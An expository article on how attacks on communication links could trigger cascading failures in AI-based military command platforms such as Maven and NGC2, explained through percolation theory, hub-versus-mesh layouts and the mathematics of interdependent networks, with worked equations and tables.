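# Cascading Failure in AI Command Networks Whose Links Are Attacked

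## What a sensor-fusing command platform is, and what a cascade is

In the military, command and control means directing forces towards a mission by collecting reports, making decisions, giving orders and checking the results. For decades, each part of that work had its own computers. Armed forces are now moving it onto command platforms, software that gathers data from many sensors and units into one picture, analyses the data with AI, and passes decisions to those who act. These platforms run over radio, satellite and cable links that an enemy can jam, cut or tamper with.

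A cascade is a chain of failures that spreads beyond the original damage as each failure causes others. In a large blackout, for example, the loss of a few power lines can leave millions of people without electricity within minutes or hours. Whether the loss of a few links could bring down a command platform in a similar way depends on the platform's design, and the United States has published a good deal about its own.

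### The American systems

The broadest American effort is a concept called Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which the Department of Defense set out in 2019. Each service had developed its own tactical network, and an Army network could not interface with a Navy one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All Domain Command and Control (JADC2)*. The department wanted to connect the sensors of all the services in a single network, and in 2023 it extended the concept to allies. Congress's audit agency, GAO, stressed in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that the concept is not itself a system. Officials have listed 12 functions that systems under it should perform, including tracking targets, generating courses of action and sharing data with allies. The early slogan promised to connect "every sensor-to-every shooter", but a senior Air Force official told GAO that people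 now largely regard this as unrealistic and unhelpful. The existing platforms overlap and are only partly connected.

The Maven Smart System is the most widely used of these platforms. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and the data company Palantir supplies the core software. It fuses drone video, satellite imagery, troop records, logistics and supply-chain status, among other data (Vincent 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Every US combatant command, a headquarters that runs operations in a region or for a function such as transport, uses it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. The number of users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine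 Corps opened accounts to authorised personnel at every echelon.

The Pentagon requested more than $2 billion for fiscal 2027 to put command software "onto a single pane of glass", including more than $1.5 billion to widen access to Maven. Its budget papers, as reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027*, describe Maven as a cloud-based application that combines thousands of data streams. The Pentagon also requested $60 million for a browser-based command centre for users with poor connections.

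The Army's own platform is Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2. It replaces separate systems for artillery, logistics and airspace with a shared data layer, which the Army calls the heart of the platform in *Army leaders* (2026). More than 40 applications from over 60 vendors appear in one interface, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*. The defence company Anduril leads work on the data layer, under a contract worth up to $1.8 billion. The next formation to receive NGC2 is I Corps, which commands troops across the Indo-Pacific. That deployment will test the software across thousands of miles, including places where communications are contested, as Ceder (2026) notes in *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*. NGC2's data layer is also meant to take in data from Maven, among other sources, as Smith (2026) explains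 in *NGC2*.

### Why fuse everything

Officials most often give speed as the reason for these platforms. In an exercise series that began before the present war with Iran, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the output of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) attributes the gain to software that highlights images for analysts and then carries each request from analyst to decision-maker to firing unit. One division's commander told a conference that the division had used NGC2 to get its processing time below four minutes per target (AFCEA, *The U.S. Army's Next Generation Command and Control Is 'Ready,' Leader Says*).

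Fusion should also leave fewer blind spots, because AI goes through the imagery first and people then look at what it flags. In Iraq and Afghanistan the United States had more cameras in the air than analysts to watch the video, and some footage was never reviewed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in 2022 one analyst would have needed 85 years to go through a single day's imagery from the satellites of one commercial company, Maxar.

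Incompatible systems are another burden. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, has described staff moving detections by hand between "about eight or nine systems" before Maven. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said 97 per cent of the time went on just collecting data.

Most of these figures come from people who run or built the programmes, so they are better evidence of why armed forces want fusion than of how much they gain from it. Fusion also removes a barrier to the spread of faults. In the old way of working, which GAO calls "swivel chair" analysis, a person reads one screen and types into another. This is slow, but a fault in one system does not pass straight into the next if somebody has to retype the data, and eight separate systems seldom stop at the same moment unless they share a part.

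### One observation, step by step

Suppose a drone films a truck. The drone sends the video by radio, private 5G or satellite, which make up the transport layer in NGC2. The video arrives at the infrastructure layer, the servers that collect different kinds of feeds. The data layer then cleans, synchronises and tags it so that software can match the truck with, for example, a radio signal intercepted from the same place.

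An AI model now searches the video for objects. In Maven, a yellow box appears around the truck on a map that multiple users see at the same time. An analyst checks the label. If a commander may want to strike, the software ranks the aircraft or guns that could do it by time, distance and fuel, and a strike request goes up the chain of command for approval. Once approved, the order goes to the firing unit. Sensors record the result and send reports back along the same kind of path so analysts can judge the damage.

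So striking a single truck involves at least three messages over radio links: the drone's report of the truck, the order to strike, and the report of the strike. One relay may carry all three.

Some of the dependence along this path is one-way. Joe Welch, an Army official, told a conference in 2024 that if the computing layer fails, the data services and applications above it also fail, according to Breaking Defense's *The ‘technology stack’ driving the Army’s next-gen C2 plans* (2024). The radios below it can keep working.

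Elsewhere the dependence runs in both directions. Eimers (2025), in *Software-defined networking provides configurable C2 for Army’s next generation data needs*, describes networks in which software steers the traffic, decides which data goes first and reconfigures connections as conditions change, so soldiers no longer configure radios by hand. If the software sends its instructions to the radios over the same network it steers, each depends on the other, and a break in either can disable both. Engineers can avoid this with a separate channel for instructions, or with radios that keep their last settings. Eimers does not say which arrangement the Army has chosen. A milder loop connects the picture and the sensors, because operators use the picture to decide where to point a drone next, and the drone's video keeps the picture current.

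### What an attack on a link does to the data

An attack on a link can leave the receiver with no data, late data, partial data or false data, and each requires a different defence.

The simplest case is when the feed stops and no data arrives. An operator can notice this if the screen shows that the feed has stopped instead of leaving the last symbol on the map.

Late data is harder to spot. When a jammer drowns out part of a radio signal, the equipment typically sends the missing pieces again, so all the data arrives, but late. It may then be stale, meaning that it was correct when a sensor recorded it but is now out of date. A truck at 50 kilometres an hour covers more than three kilometres in the four minutes that NGC2 takes to process a target. With another ten minutes of delay on the link, the truck is over eleven kilometres from where the map shows it.

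Data is partial when it arrives from only some sources, or when a crowded link carries short text messages but drops video. The picture may still look complete. An empty valley on the map can mean that no one is there or that no sensor is reporting from it. Unless the software marks the difference, neither a person nor an AI model given the same data can tell which is true.

Jamming alone seldom produces false data, because digital links check what arrives and discard what noise has garbled. An attacker usually has to break into a device, hold the right keys, or fool the sensor itself, and the link then appears to be working normally. Fusion can spread false data further than the other three effects, since one platform sends the same false report to every user. Fusion can also catch the error if other sensors see the same spot and the software compares their reports.

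Most mathematical models of network failure treat a link as either present or gone, which covers only the first of these effects. This seriously limits how well their results apply to command platforms.

### Nodes, links and a drawing with six dots

The vocabulary for cascades comes mainly from network science. A node is any element of a network. A small command network might have six nodes: a drone, a scout, a battery of guns, a radio relay, a server and a generator. A connectivity link carries data, power or orders between two nodes of the same network. In this example, connectivity links join the relay to the drone, the scout, the guns and the server.

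Two arrows added to the drawing are dependency links, meaning that the node at an arrow's head stops working if the node at its tail fails. One runs from the generator to the server, which stops when it loses power. The other runs from the server to the relay, which in this drawing takes its channel settings from the server and stops without them.

If the drone is removed, the rest of the network keeps working. Removing the generator stops the server and then the relay, after which the drone, the scout and the guns can no longer reach one another, though all are undamaged. This chain of failures is a cascade. Here it also causes a partition, the splitting of a network into parts that cannot communicate.

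Cutting a link can have nearly the same effect. If the link between the server and the relay is cut, no node is damaged, but the relay stops because it no longer receives settings, and the field units lose contact with each other as well as with the server. If the relay could keep working with its last settings, the field units would lose contact only with the server. Local autonomy is this ability of a unit or machine to keep doing its main job, perhaps less well, when it is cut off from the platform.

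A targeted attack, unlike random loss, removes nodes or links because they are important. If one of the six nodes in the drawing fails at random, there is a one-half chance that it is the drone, the scout or the guns, and the others stay connected. An attacker who knows the layout will pick one of the other three nodes.

Several nodes can also fail together without any of them causing the others to fail, because they share a part, supplier, model or input. This is called common-cause failure. Maven was exposed to it because its language-model tools ran on the models of one company, Anthropic. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026, a senior official, Emil Michael, conceded that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". A second server would not have helped, since it would have run the same model.

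### Two meanings of coupling

Coupling means different things in accident research and network science. The accident-research sense comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), a study of hazardous technologies such as nuclear plants, chemical works and aircraft. Perrow calls a process tightly coupled when it has so little slack in time or supplies that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Its steps cannot be delayed or reordered, and nobody can improvise a substitute for a missing part. A chemical reactor is tightly coupled, while a university is loosely coupled because a class can meet the following week if the lecturer falls ill.

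In network science, coupling strength, written q, is the fraction of nodes in one network that depend on a node in another. If the drone, scout, guns and relay form one network and the server and generator form another, q is 0.25 for the first network, because one of its four nodes depends on the server.

That number doesn't measure how long a node can run without the platform. The value of q is 0.25 whether the relay can run for a day on its old settings or stops within a second. In Perrow's terms, the first arrangement is loosely coupled, because someone can repair the server before anything else fails, and the second is tightly coupled. A designer can therefore reduce the risk of a cascade by making fewer nodes depend on the platform or by letting each dependent node run longer without it.

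Faster targeting tends to reduce slack. In the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets, about one every 86 seconds. Staff will have prepared many of those strikes in advance and worked on others in parallel, so 86 seconds is not how long anyone had to consider a target. Even so, pausing for an hour at that pace would delay about forty strikes, which gives a commander a strong reason not to pause. Command is less rigid than a reactor, though. In the Army's desert trial of NGC2 in July 2026, some soldiers kept whiteboard maps beside their new tablets, the kind of substitute that a tightly coupled process lacks.

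### What stands in for direct evidence

No public record shows a fused AI command platform collapsing because an enemy attacked its links. The platforms are new, and armed forces have good reason to keep such a failure secret, so the lack of a record proves little either way. The evidence has to come from mathematical theory, computer simulation, laboratory experiments on AI systems with missing or false inputs, investigations of blackouts, attacks on the control links of civil systems, and older or simpler command networks that lost links in war and in exercises. Military researchers have also had to borrow evidence from other systems. In *Operational Resilience of Command and Control Systems*, Alderson, Eisenberg and colleagues (2020) set out to model command and control as physical, information and social networks that depend on one another, under both random and targeted attack. They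 tried their methods on a real system, the South Korean power grid and the organisations that manage its blackouts. A power grid's layout is known and its physics are well understood, but failure spreads through it differently, which affects every comparison with a command platform. When a power line fails, its current shifts at once onto the remaining lines and may overload them, whereas a message that loses its route can wait, take another path or go by hand.

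## How a single network breaks when nodes or links are lost

In a network without dependency links, a node stops working only if something destroys it. The danger is that the surviving nodes lose contact with one another. In *On Distributed Communications* (1964), Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how to lay out a network so that several hundred communications stations could still talk to one another after an enemy nuclear attack.

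### Baran's three layouts

In a centralized network, every station has a single link to one central node, so if that node is lost, no station can communicate with any other. A decentralized network joins several such stars into a larger star and adds a link that forms a loop. Losing a few nodes can still destroy communication, though the network does not depend entirely on one. In a distributed network, each station has links to several neighbours, as in a grid of streets, so a message can take many routes.

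Baran measured damage by the share of stations that survived the attack and could still reach the largest group of survivors. He counted smaller groups as useless, which he thought was cautious. He measured the supply of links by a redundancy level, which is one for a network with just enough links to join every station and two for a network with twice as many. In a large grid, the level is the number of links per station.

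He then simulated attacks on a grid of 324 stations, 18 by 18, giving every station the same chance of destruction. Spreading an attack evenly suits a grid because no station is a much better target than another. The alternative was to cut a grid in two. If 32 links crossed the middle, an attacker needed 288 weapons, each with a 50 per cent chance of a kill, to have a more than 90 per cent chance of success. Even then, the largest group could hold almost half the stations.

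At a redundancy level of about three, nearly all the stations that survived even a very heavy attack could still reach one another. Baran concluded that three or four times the minimum number of links was enough, and that adding more helped little. His curves also showed that the network withstood a growing attack up to a certain level and then deteriorated quickly. Losing links mattered less than losing stations. With every station intact, having links out of service about half the time did little harm.

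These results depend on two conditions. The first is that the network must find whatever route still exists. When Baran gave each pair of stations three separate routes fixed in advance, even slightly unreliable nodes or links caused a marked loss of communication. He proposed letting each station choose the next step for a message using what it had recently learned about its neighbours, with no central control point. If central software steers the traffic, as in the Army networks that Eimers describes, the network meets this condition only while the radios can reach that software or can choose routes without it.

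The other condition is that links fail more or less independently. Baran's 1962 paper *On Distributed Communications Networks* argued that extra links can increase reliability exponentially, but only if the disturbance affects each added link independently. Four radio links on the same band, all within range of one jammer, may be little more reliable than one.

### Random loss and the threshold

Percolation theory, a branch of mathematics and physics that studies questions such as whether water can soak through a porous stone, explains where such break-points lie. Researchers apply it to a network by removing nodes or links at random and tracking the size of the largest connected group. In a large network with plenty of links, that group holds a sizeable share of all nodes and is called the giant component. The percolation threshold is the share of surviving nodes or links below which the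 giant component disappears.

The mathematics is simplest for a random network, in which chance alone decides which nodes have links to each other. Let k be the average number of links per node, p the share of nodes that survive, and S the share of the original nodes in the giant component. The general equations that Li, Liu and colleagues (2021) derive in *Percolation on complex networks* then reduce to

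S = p(1 − exp(−kS))

A node belongs to the giant component if it survives, which has probability p, and at least one of its links leads there. In a random network with an average of k links per node before any losses, the chance that none of a node's links lead there is exp(−kS), where S is the fraction of the original nodes in the giant component. Therefore S = p(1 − exp(−kS)). S appears on both sides because a node is in the giant component only if one of its neighbours is.

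The equation always has the solution S = 0. When S is very small, the right-hand side is close to pkS, so a solution above zero exists only if pk is greater than 1. The threshold is therefore p = 1/k. With an average of four links per node, the giant component lasts until three quarters of the nodes are lost. After half the nodes are lost, the giant component contains 40 per cent of the original nodes, or four in five of the surviving nodes. After 70 per cent are lost, it contains 9 per cent of the original nodes.

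Random loss of links has the same threshold as random loss of nodes. Suppose a message spreads through a random network where each node it reaches has k further links on average, and each link carries it to a working node with probability p. The message keeps spreading only if each node passes it to more than one new node on average, so pk must exceed 1 whether links or nodes fail. Above the threshold, more of the network stays connected when links fail. *Feedback percolation on complex networks* (2026) gives both formulas for the size of the giant component, and the one for nodes has an extra factor p because dead nodes cannot belong to it. If half the links fail in a random network with four links per node, 80 per cent of the nodes stay connected, compared with 40 per cent if half the nodes fail.

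The two thresholds differ in some layouts. On a square grid, according to Li and colleagues, about 59 per cent of the nodes must survive, but only 50 per cent of the links. Such a grid, which has a redundancy level of two, would therefore be at its breaking point with half its links down. The tolerance for very unreliable links that Baran reported must come from his denser grids.

### Why hubs help against accidents and hurt under attack

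In a random network, most nodes have a similar number of links, but many real networks have a few hubs with a great many links, while the large majority of nodes have one or two. Physicists call such a network scale-free if the number of links per node follows a power law. In 2000, Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared a scale-free network with a random one, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*.

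The scale-free network coped better with accidents. Losing 5 per cent of its nodes at random did not lengthen the average route between the rest, and with further losses the largest connected group shrank slowly without a clear breaking point. But removing the best-connected 5 per cent doubled the average route, and the network fell apart once about 18 per cent had been removed. Under attack, the breaking point was about 3 per cent on a map of 6,209 networks that made up the Internet and 6.7 per cent on a sample of 325,729 web pages.

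That paper puts the breaking point of the random network under random loss at 28 per cent, but the 1/k rule above gives 75 per cent for four links per node. Barabási's later textbook *Network Science* uses the 1/k rule, and the correction makes the contrast between random loss and attack larger.

Hubs protect a network against accidents because a random failure usually hits one of the many nodes with few links. The threshold, the share of nodes that must survive to keep the network connected, is generally the average number of links per node divided by the difference between the average squared number of links and the average number of links. A few large hubs greatly raise the average square, which pushes the threshold towards zero. For a map of 192,244 Internet routers, *Network Science* calculates that about 97 per cent would have to fail at random before the network broke up. Using the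 real layouts, it estimates that the router network would break up after losing 92 per cent of its nodes at random or 16 per cent under attack. For a power grid, which has no comparable hubs, the estimates are 61 and 20 per cent. The attack figure for routers is about five times the 3 per cent that Albert and colleagues found, partly because one map counts routers and the other counts whole networks. The breaking point of a command network would also depend on what the analyst counted as a node.

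In *Network robustness and fragility*, Callaway, Newman and colleagues solved the case of a scale-free network exactly and found that removing as little as 1 per cent of the nodes can destroy the giant component. The network can also look robust, because the attacker has to remove every node with more than about ten links. Whether that is feasible depends on how hard each of those nodes is to find and hit, which most models leave out because they only count removals.

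Removing the best-connected nodes first isn't necessarily the most damaging attack. An attacker would have to try about 10^15 combinations to find the smallest damaging set of nodes by brute force in a network of only 50 nodes, so researchers use approximate methods (Artime, Grassia and colleagues, 2024, *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*). Testing a design by simulated attack gives only an upper limit on the network's safety margin, since a cleverer attack might need fewer removals (*Network Topology Evaluation and Dismantling*, 2026).

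### Attacks on links

An enemy with jammers attacks links more often than nodes, but there is less research on link attacks. Holme, Kim and colleagues compared the two in *Attack vulnerability of complex networks* (2002). They ranked nodes and links by how well connected they were and by how many of the network's shortest routes ran through them. For links, the number of routes usually predicted damage better. A link between two hubs often has alternatives, while a link between two otherwise separate clusters may have none, even if the nodes at its ends have few links.

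On a map of the Internet, removing the top 1 per cent of nodes cut the largest connected group to between 62 and 66 per cent of its original size. Removing the top 1 per cent of links cut it to 68 per cent when the researchers recalculated the routes after every removal, but left at least 93 per cent under the other ways of ranking links. Removing a hub also removes all its links, so attacking a node usually does more damage than attacking a link. In a random network with six links per node, none of these attacks reduced the largest group below 99 per cent.

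A well-planned attack on links may also give little warning. Artime and colleagues note that researchers have studied targeted attacks on links less than those on nodes. In *Criticality and universality in network dismantling*, Cirigliano, Castellano and colleagues (2026) have since studied an attack that always removes the link whose loss weakens the network most. Those links lie on loops, which give messages a second route. In both random networks and networks with hubs, a giant component remained until the last loops were gone, then vanished abruptly. When a random network loses links at random, the giant component instead shrinks smoothly to nothing. During a targeted attack, an operator who watched only the share of nodes still connected could therefore mistake a network close to collapse for a healthy one.

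### One hub or a mesh

The table shows roughly how many sensors can still reach one another in two networks of 100 sensors. In the star, each sensor has one link to a central hub. In the mesh, each has links to four others picked at random and can pass on messages for them. The star uses 100 links and the mesh 200. The mesh has a threshold of one third, because a message that arrives over one link can leave by only three others. The mesh figures are calculated from equations that Li and colleagues give for large networks.

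| Loss | One hub | Mesh with four links each |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of nodes, at random | 80, or none if the hub is among them (a 20% chance) | 80 |
| 50% of nodes, at random | 50, or none (a 50% chance) | 43 |
| 70% of nodes, at random | 30, or none (a 70% chance) | small groups only |
| 50% of links, at random | 50 | 85 |
| The best-connected node | none | 99 |

The star has no threshold level of loss at which it breaks down. It works for every surviving sensor until the hub is lost, and then for none, so under very heavy random loss it has some chance of outlasting the mesh. But an attacker who knows where the hub is can disable the whole star with one strike. The mesh has no such target because every sensor has four links.

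The mesh appears robust partly because its links join random pairs. Radios usually reach only nearby sensors. If each sensor were linked to its four nearest neighbours on a square grid, the threshold would be 59 per cent, so losing half the sensors would leave only fragments.

### What the connected share leaves out

All these results judge how well a network works by how well its nodes stay connected, which ignores delay. In one of the networks that Holme and colleagues tested, most links ran between neighbours and a few shortcuts spanned long distances. Removing 1 per cent of the links left every node connected, but the average closeness of the nodes, measured by the inverse of the route length, fell to 54 per cent of its original value. Even in the undamaged mesh above, a message between two sensors takes more than three steps on average, compared with two in the star. Each extra step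 takes time, and a report on a moving truck becomes less useful as it ages.

The percolation measure also leaves out capacity. In Baran's design, a station that could send 1.5 million bits per second through a quiet network might get only 0.5 million when the network was busy. The station is still fully connected by this measure, even if it can no longer send video. Attacks make this worse because fewer links must carry the same traffic, and in some systems the extra load causes further failures.

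A disconnected node may also still be useful. Artime and colleagues explain that percolation is linked to breakdown because of the assumption that a system must be globally connected to work. They also report that researchers disagree on when a network has failed, with thresholds ranging from 1 to 80 per cent of its original size. A gun crew with its own scout may fight on for hours without the platform, so a design with that much local autonomy is better than the share of its nodes still connected suggests.

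A network can fail at its task even when its surviving nodes remain connected. If 100 sensors in a mesh all send their data to one server that runs the AI, losing that server leaves the sensors connected but their data unanalysed.

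## Why two networks that need each other can collapse at once

In a random network that loses nodes by chance, the giant component shrinks smoothly until nothing is left. In *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009) calculated that when two networks depend on each other, one more small loss can destroy a large working core completely. This happens at a level of damage that either network alone would survive. *Nature* published a version of the paper in 2010, and much of the later theory of cascades between networks builds on it.

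### Two networks with one partner per node

The model has two networks, A and B, with the same number of nodes. Within each network, connectivity links join nodes at random. Every node in A also has one partner in B, picked at random, and if either partner stops, so does the other. A node also stops if it is outside the giant component of its own network, even if it is undamaged and its partner still works. Buldyrev and colleagues had in mind power stations and the computers that control them, and used the Italian blackout of 2003 as their example.

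In a command platform modelled this way, network A holds the sensors and units in the field, such as drones, scouts, gun crews and relays, and the radio links between them. Network B holds the servers and communications equipment, and the links over which they share data. A drone depends on the server that processes its video, since without it nobody sees what the drone films. Making the server depend on the drone is harder to justify. That rule fits a server that rides in a vehicle, runs off the vehicle's generator and handles only that vehicle's sensors. But a data centre far from the fighting keeps running when a drone crashes, and many units can carry on for a while without a server. A real platform therefore has far fewer of these two-way dependencies than the model, and the outcome changes when only some nodes have a partner.

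The rule about the giant component is also harsh. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020), a review co-written by Buldyrev, warns that the model does not apply directly even to power grids. Part of a grid can keep supplying power after it separates from the rest, and operators can split a grid on purpose to stop a cascade. A gun crew with its own scout could similarly keep working after it is cut off.

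When the failures stop, the mutual giant component remains, which is the set of nodes that stay connected in both networks. Any two of its members are connected by a path in A and another in B, and both paths pass only through other members.

### The cascade, stage by stage

*Dynamics of critical cascades in interdependent networks* (Dilmoney, Gross and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mechanism with three pairs of partners. Suppose the three field nodes are a relay, a scout and a gun crew, each paired with a server, and neither partner in a pair can work without the other. If the relay fails, the scout drops out too, because it reached everyone else only through the relay, and the servers of both stop. The gun crew's server reached the other servers only through those two, so it is now isolated and stops. The gun crew then stops as well, although its own radio links worked throughout.

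In a large network this happens to many nodes at a time. The table shows the share of each network's nodes still working after each stage, calculated from the 2009 paper's recursion. The calculation is for nodes with four links on average in their own network and an attack that destroys field nodes at random.

| Stage | Which nodes lose contact | 70% survive the attack | 60% survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
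| Attack | – | 70 | 60 |
| 1 | field nodes | 65 | 53 |
| 2 | servers | 59 | 43 |
| 3 | field nodes | 57 | 39 |
| 5 | field nodes | 56 | 34 |
| 10 | servers | 56 | 27 |
| 14 | servers | 56 | 11 |
| 15 | field nodes | 56 | 0 |

With 70 per cent left, the second stage does slightly more damage than the first, but each later stage does less than the one before, and the cascade stops. With 60 per cent left, the cascade also seems to be dying out at first, as the loss per stage falls from nine percentage points in the second stage to 1.4 in the eighth. The losses then grow again, and nothing is left after the fifteenth stage.

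### From the recursion to two equations

The calculation needs one function. Let g(x) be the fraction of surviving nodes that belong to the giant component when a random share x of a network's nodes survives. For a random network, g is the largest solution of

g = 1 − exp(−kxg)

which is the single-network equation in another form, since the giant component S is x times g.

After the attack, a share p of the nodes in A survives, and a share p × g(p) of A's original nodes is in its giant component. With p = 0.6 and k = 4, the second share is 0.6 × 0.879, or 53 per cent.

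Only the partners of these nodes are still running in B. The links in B are independent of the links in A, so these survivors are a random sample of B's nodes. If x₁ is their share of B, the share of B that stays connected is x₁ × g(x₁) = 0.527 × 0.824, or 43 per cent.

The failures then return to A, where the calculation is harder because everything still working already belongs to one connected group. Buldyrev and colleagues solved this by noting that the latest failures are random with respect to A's links, so removing them from the connected group has the same effect as removing the same fraction of everything that survived the attack. The third stage is therefore equivalent to a single new attack on A that leaves a share x₂ = p × g(x₁) = 0.494 × 0.791, or 39 per cent.

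Every later stage repeats this step. Starting from x₀ = p, the rule is

xₙ = p × g(xₙ₋₁)

and the share still working after stage n is xₙ₋₁ × g(xₙ₋₁). The cascade ends when the numbers stop changing. At that point two equations hold together:

x = p × g_A(y)
y = p × g_B(x)

Here g_A and g_B are the function g for each network, y is the share of nodes that a single attack on A would have had to leave to do the same damage, and x is the same for B. The mutual giant component is xy/p. If both are random networks with the same average number of links k, x equals y and the pair reduces to one equation:

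S = p(1 − exp(−kS))²

The equation differs from the one for a single network only in the square, which appears because a node now needs at least one link to the working group in its own network and its partner needs one too. Son, Bizhani and colleagues (2011), in *Percolation Theory on Interdependent Networks Based on Epidemic Spreading*, derived the same result from this condition alone, without following the cascade. Their derivation is a useful check on the recursion.

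The equation has a solution above zero only if p is at least 2.4554/k. At that threshold, the mutual giant component still holds 1.2564/k of the original nodes. The 2009 paper's abstract gives 2.445, but this is a misprint, because its own equations lead to 2.4554 and Son and colleagues calculated 2.455407. A single random network needs an average of only one link per node to have a giant component, while a pair needs about two and a half even without an attack.

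With four links per node, a single network keeps a giant component until only 25 per cent of its nodes remain, while a pair of interdependent networks collapses when about 61 per cent remain. Just before the pair collapses, about 31 per cent of its nodes still work. When 70 per cent remain, the dependence seems to do fairly little damage, since the pair keeps about 56 per cent of its nodes working and a single network keeps 65 per cent. When 60 per cent remain, a single network still keeps 53 per cent working, but the pair keeps none.

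### Losing links instead of nodes

Jamming removes links and leaves the nodes intact. The same equations cover this case, provided the lost links are scattered at random.

Suppose a share t of the links survives in both networks. No node dies, so p is 1, and each node keeps 4t links on average:

S = (1 − exp(−4tS))²

This is the node equation with p set to 1 and k set to 4t. It has a solution above zero only if 4t is at least 2.4554, so about 61 per cent of links must survive, the same threshold as for nodes. The share of nodes still working at that threshold is 1.2564/2.4554, or about 51 per cent, compared with 31 per cent when nodes are attacked. As in a single network, more nodes stay connected when links are attacked, because the attack itself removes no nodes.

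An enemy may be able to jam the radios in the field but not reach the cables between the servers. If only the field network loses links, its average falls to 4t while the servers keep four:

S = (1 − exp(−4tS))(1 − exp(−4S))

Solving for t shows how many links the field network needs to keep a given share S of the nodes working:

t = −ln(1 − S/(1 − exp(−4S))) / 4S

The equation gives 45 per cent of the links for S = 0.6, a minimum of about 43 per cent for S = 0.46, and 47 per cent for S = 0.3. As jamming removes links, S falls until about 46 per cent of the nodes are working. Once fewer than about 43 per cent of the links remain, the only solution is S = 0. The intact server network helps a good deal, but a field network that did not depend on servers could keep working until only 25 per cent of its links remained.

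A denser server network helps further. With eight links per node instead of four, the same calculation would put the threshold at about 33 per cent of the field links, with about 33 per cent of nodes still working just before the collapse. *Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010) describes the general pattern: the more the two networks' average numbers of links per node differ, the lower the threshold and the smaller the final drop, until the pair behaves like the sparser network on its own.

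### Why the drop is sudden

Suppose the working group has shrunk to 5 per cent of all nodes, and no node has failed outright. With four links per node, the chance that a given node has at least one link into that group is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18 per cent. In a single network, that is enough to sustain the group and even enlarge it. In a pair, the node's partner needs such a link too, and the chance of both is 18 per cent of 18 per cent, or about 3 per cent, which is too low to sustain a group of 5 per cent. Because small mutual components cannot sustain themselves, a shrinking one either stays large or disappears abruptly.

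The two constants come from the same effect. Let u stand for kS, the average number of links that a node has into the working group. The single-network equation then becomes

pk = u / (1 − exp(−u))

As the group dwindles and u approaches zero, the right-hand side falls towards its lowest value, 1. The group can therefore shrink all the way to nothing as pk falls to 1. For a pair the equation is

pk = u / (1 − exp(−u))²

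When u is small, the right-hand side is now roughly 1/u, so it rises as the group shrinks. Its lowest value is 2.4554, at u = 1.2564. If pk drops below 2.4554, no group of any size satisfies the equation.

### Why the cascade lingers near the threshold

The slow middle of the cascade comes from the branching factor, the number of further failures that each failure causes. *Simultaneous first and second order percolation transitions in interdependent networks* (Zhou, Bashan and colleagues, 2012) tracks this factor through individual simulated cascades. It starts below one because both networks still have plenty of links, so a loss in one does less damage in the other. Each round of failures removes more links from both networks, and the factor rises. When it reaches one, each failure causes one more, so the damage continues at a steady rate. Once enough nodes have failed, the factor rises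 above one and both networks collapse quickly.

The length of this plateau depends on how close the pair is to its threshold. Below the threshold, Buldyrev and colleagues found that the number of stages grows as one over the square root of the distance to it, so a pair four times closer takes about twice as many stages to collapse. Exactly at the threshold, the number of stages grows with the number of nodes, N. The 2009 paper reported that it grows as the fourth root of N. Zhou and colleagues measured each simulated pair at its own exact threshold instead of at the theoretical average, and found that it grows as the cube root, so a pair a thousand times larger takes ten times as many stages.

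When a network is on the brink of collapse, whether a cascade dies out or brings everything down depends partly on chance. Dilmoney and colleagues treat the failures like a population in which each individual has one child on average, so a small family usually dies out but can grow. The chance of collapse depends on the cube of the number of initial failures, divided by the network's size, N. A network a thousand times larger therefore needs only ten times as many initial failures for collapse to be equally likely.

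Valdez and colleagues point out that someone who acts during this slow plateau could stop the cascade with few resources. The model counts stages, not seconds, so it doesn't show whether a command staff would have time to act. The fifteen stages in the table could be over before anyone reads an alert if each server drops out the moment its partner does, but they would take several hours if each server ran for an hour on a battery. The staff would also have to recognise the danger, which is hard because losses that get smaller from one stage to the next look like recovery.

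### Two films that heat each other

Nearly all the evidence for this theory comes from equations and simulations, but a group centred on Bar-Ilan University in Israel has built a physical version. In *Interdependent Superconducting Networks*, Bonamassa, Gross and colleagues (2022) stacked two thin films of indium oxide, separated by a layer that blocks electric current but conducts heat. At about three degrees above absolute zero, each film behaves as a network of tiny junctions that carry current without resistance. As the temperature rises, the junctions in a film on its own lose this property one after another, so the film changes gradually.

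When the researchers instead ran a strong current through both films at once, the films changed state together in a single jump. A junction that fails gives off heat, which can push the junction facing it in the other film over its limit. The current there takes other routes and overloads more junctions, whose heat then affects the first film. Current acts like the connectivity links in a network, and heat acts like the dependency links. The films also recovered at a different temperature from the one at which they had failed, because heat from the failed junctions kept their neighbours from recovering. If command networks behaved in the same way, restoring the last few lost links would not be enough to bring a platform back.

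Gross, Volotsenko and colleagues (2024), in *The microscopic origin of abrupt transitions in interdependent systems*, then timed the change. Very close to the critical current, the resistance stayed almost flat for thousands of seconds and then dropped abruptly, although a single exchange of heat between the films takes about a microsecond or less. During the wait, each junction that switched caused on average one other to switch, and the wait lengthened with the cube root of the sample's size, as in the percolation model. They tested the recovery from normal to superconducting and expect the reverse to work the same way. The experiment shows that the mechanism occurs in physically coupled systems, but it gives no indication of how strongly the servers and units of a command platform depend on each other.

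### Why small networks blur the threshold

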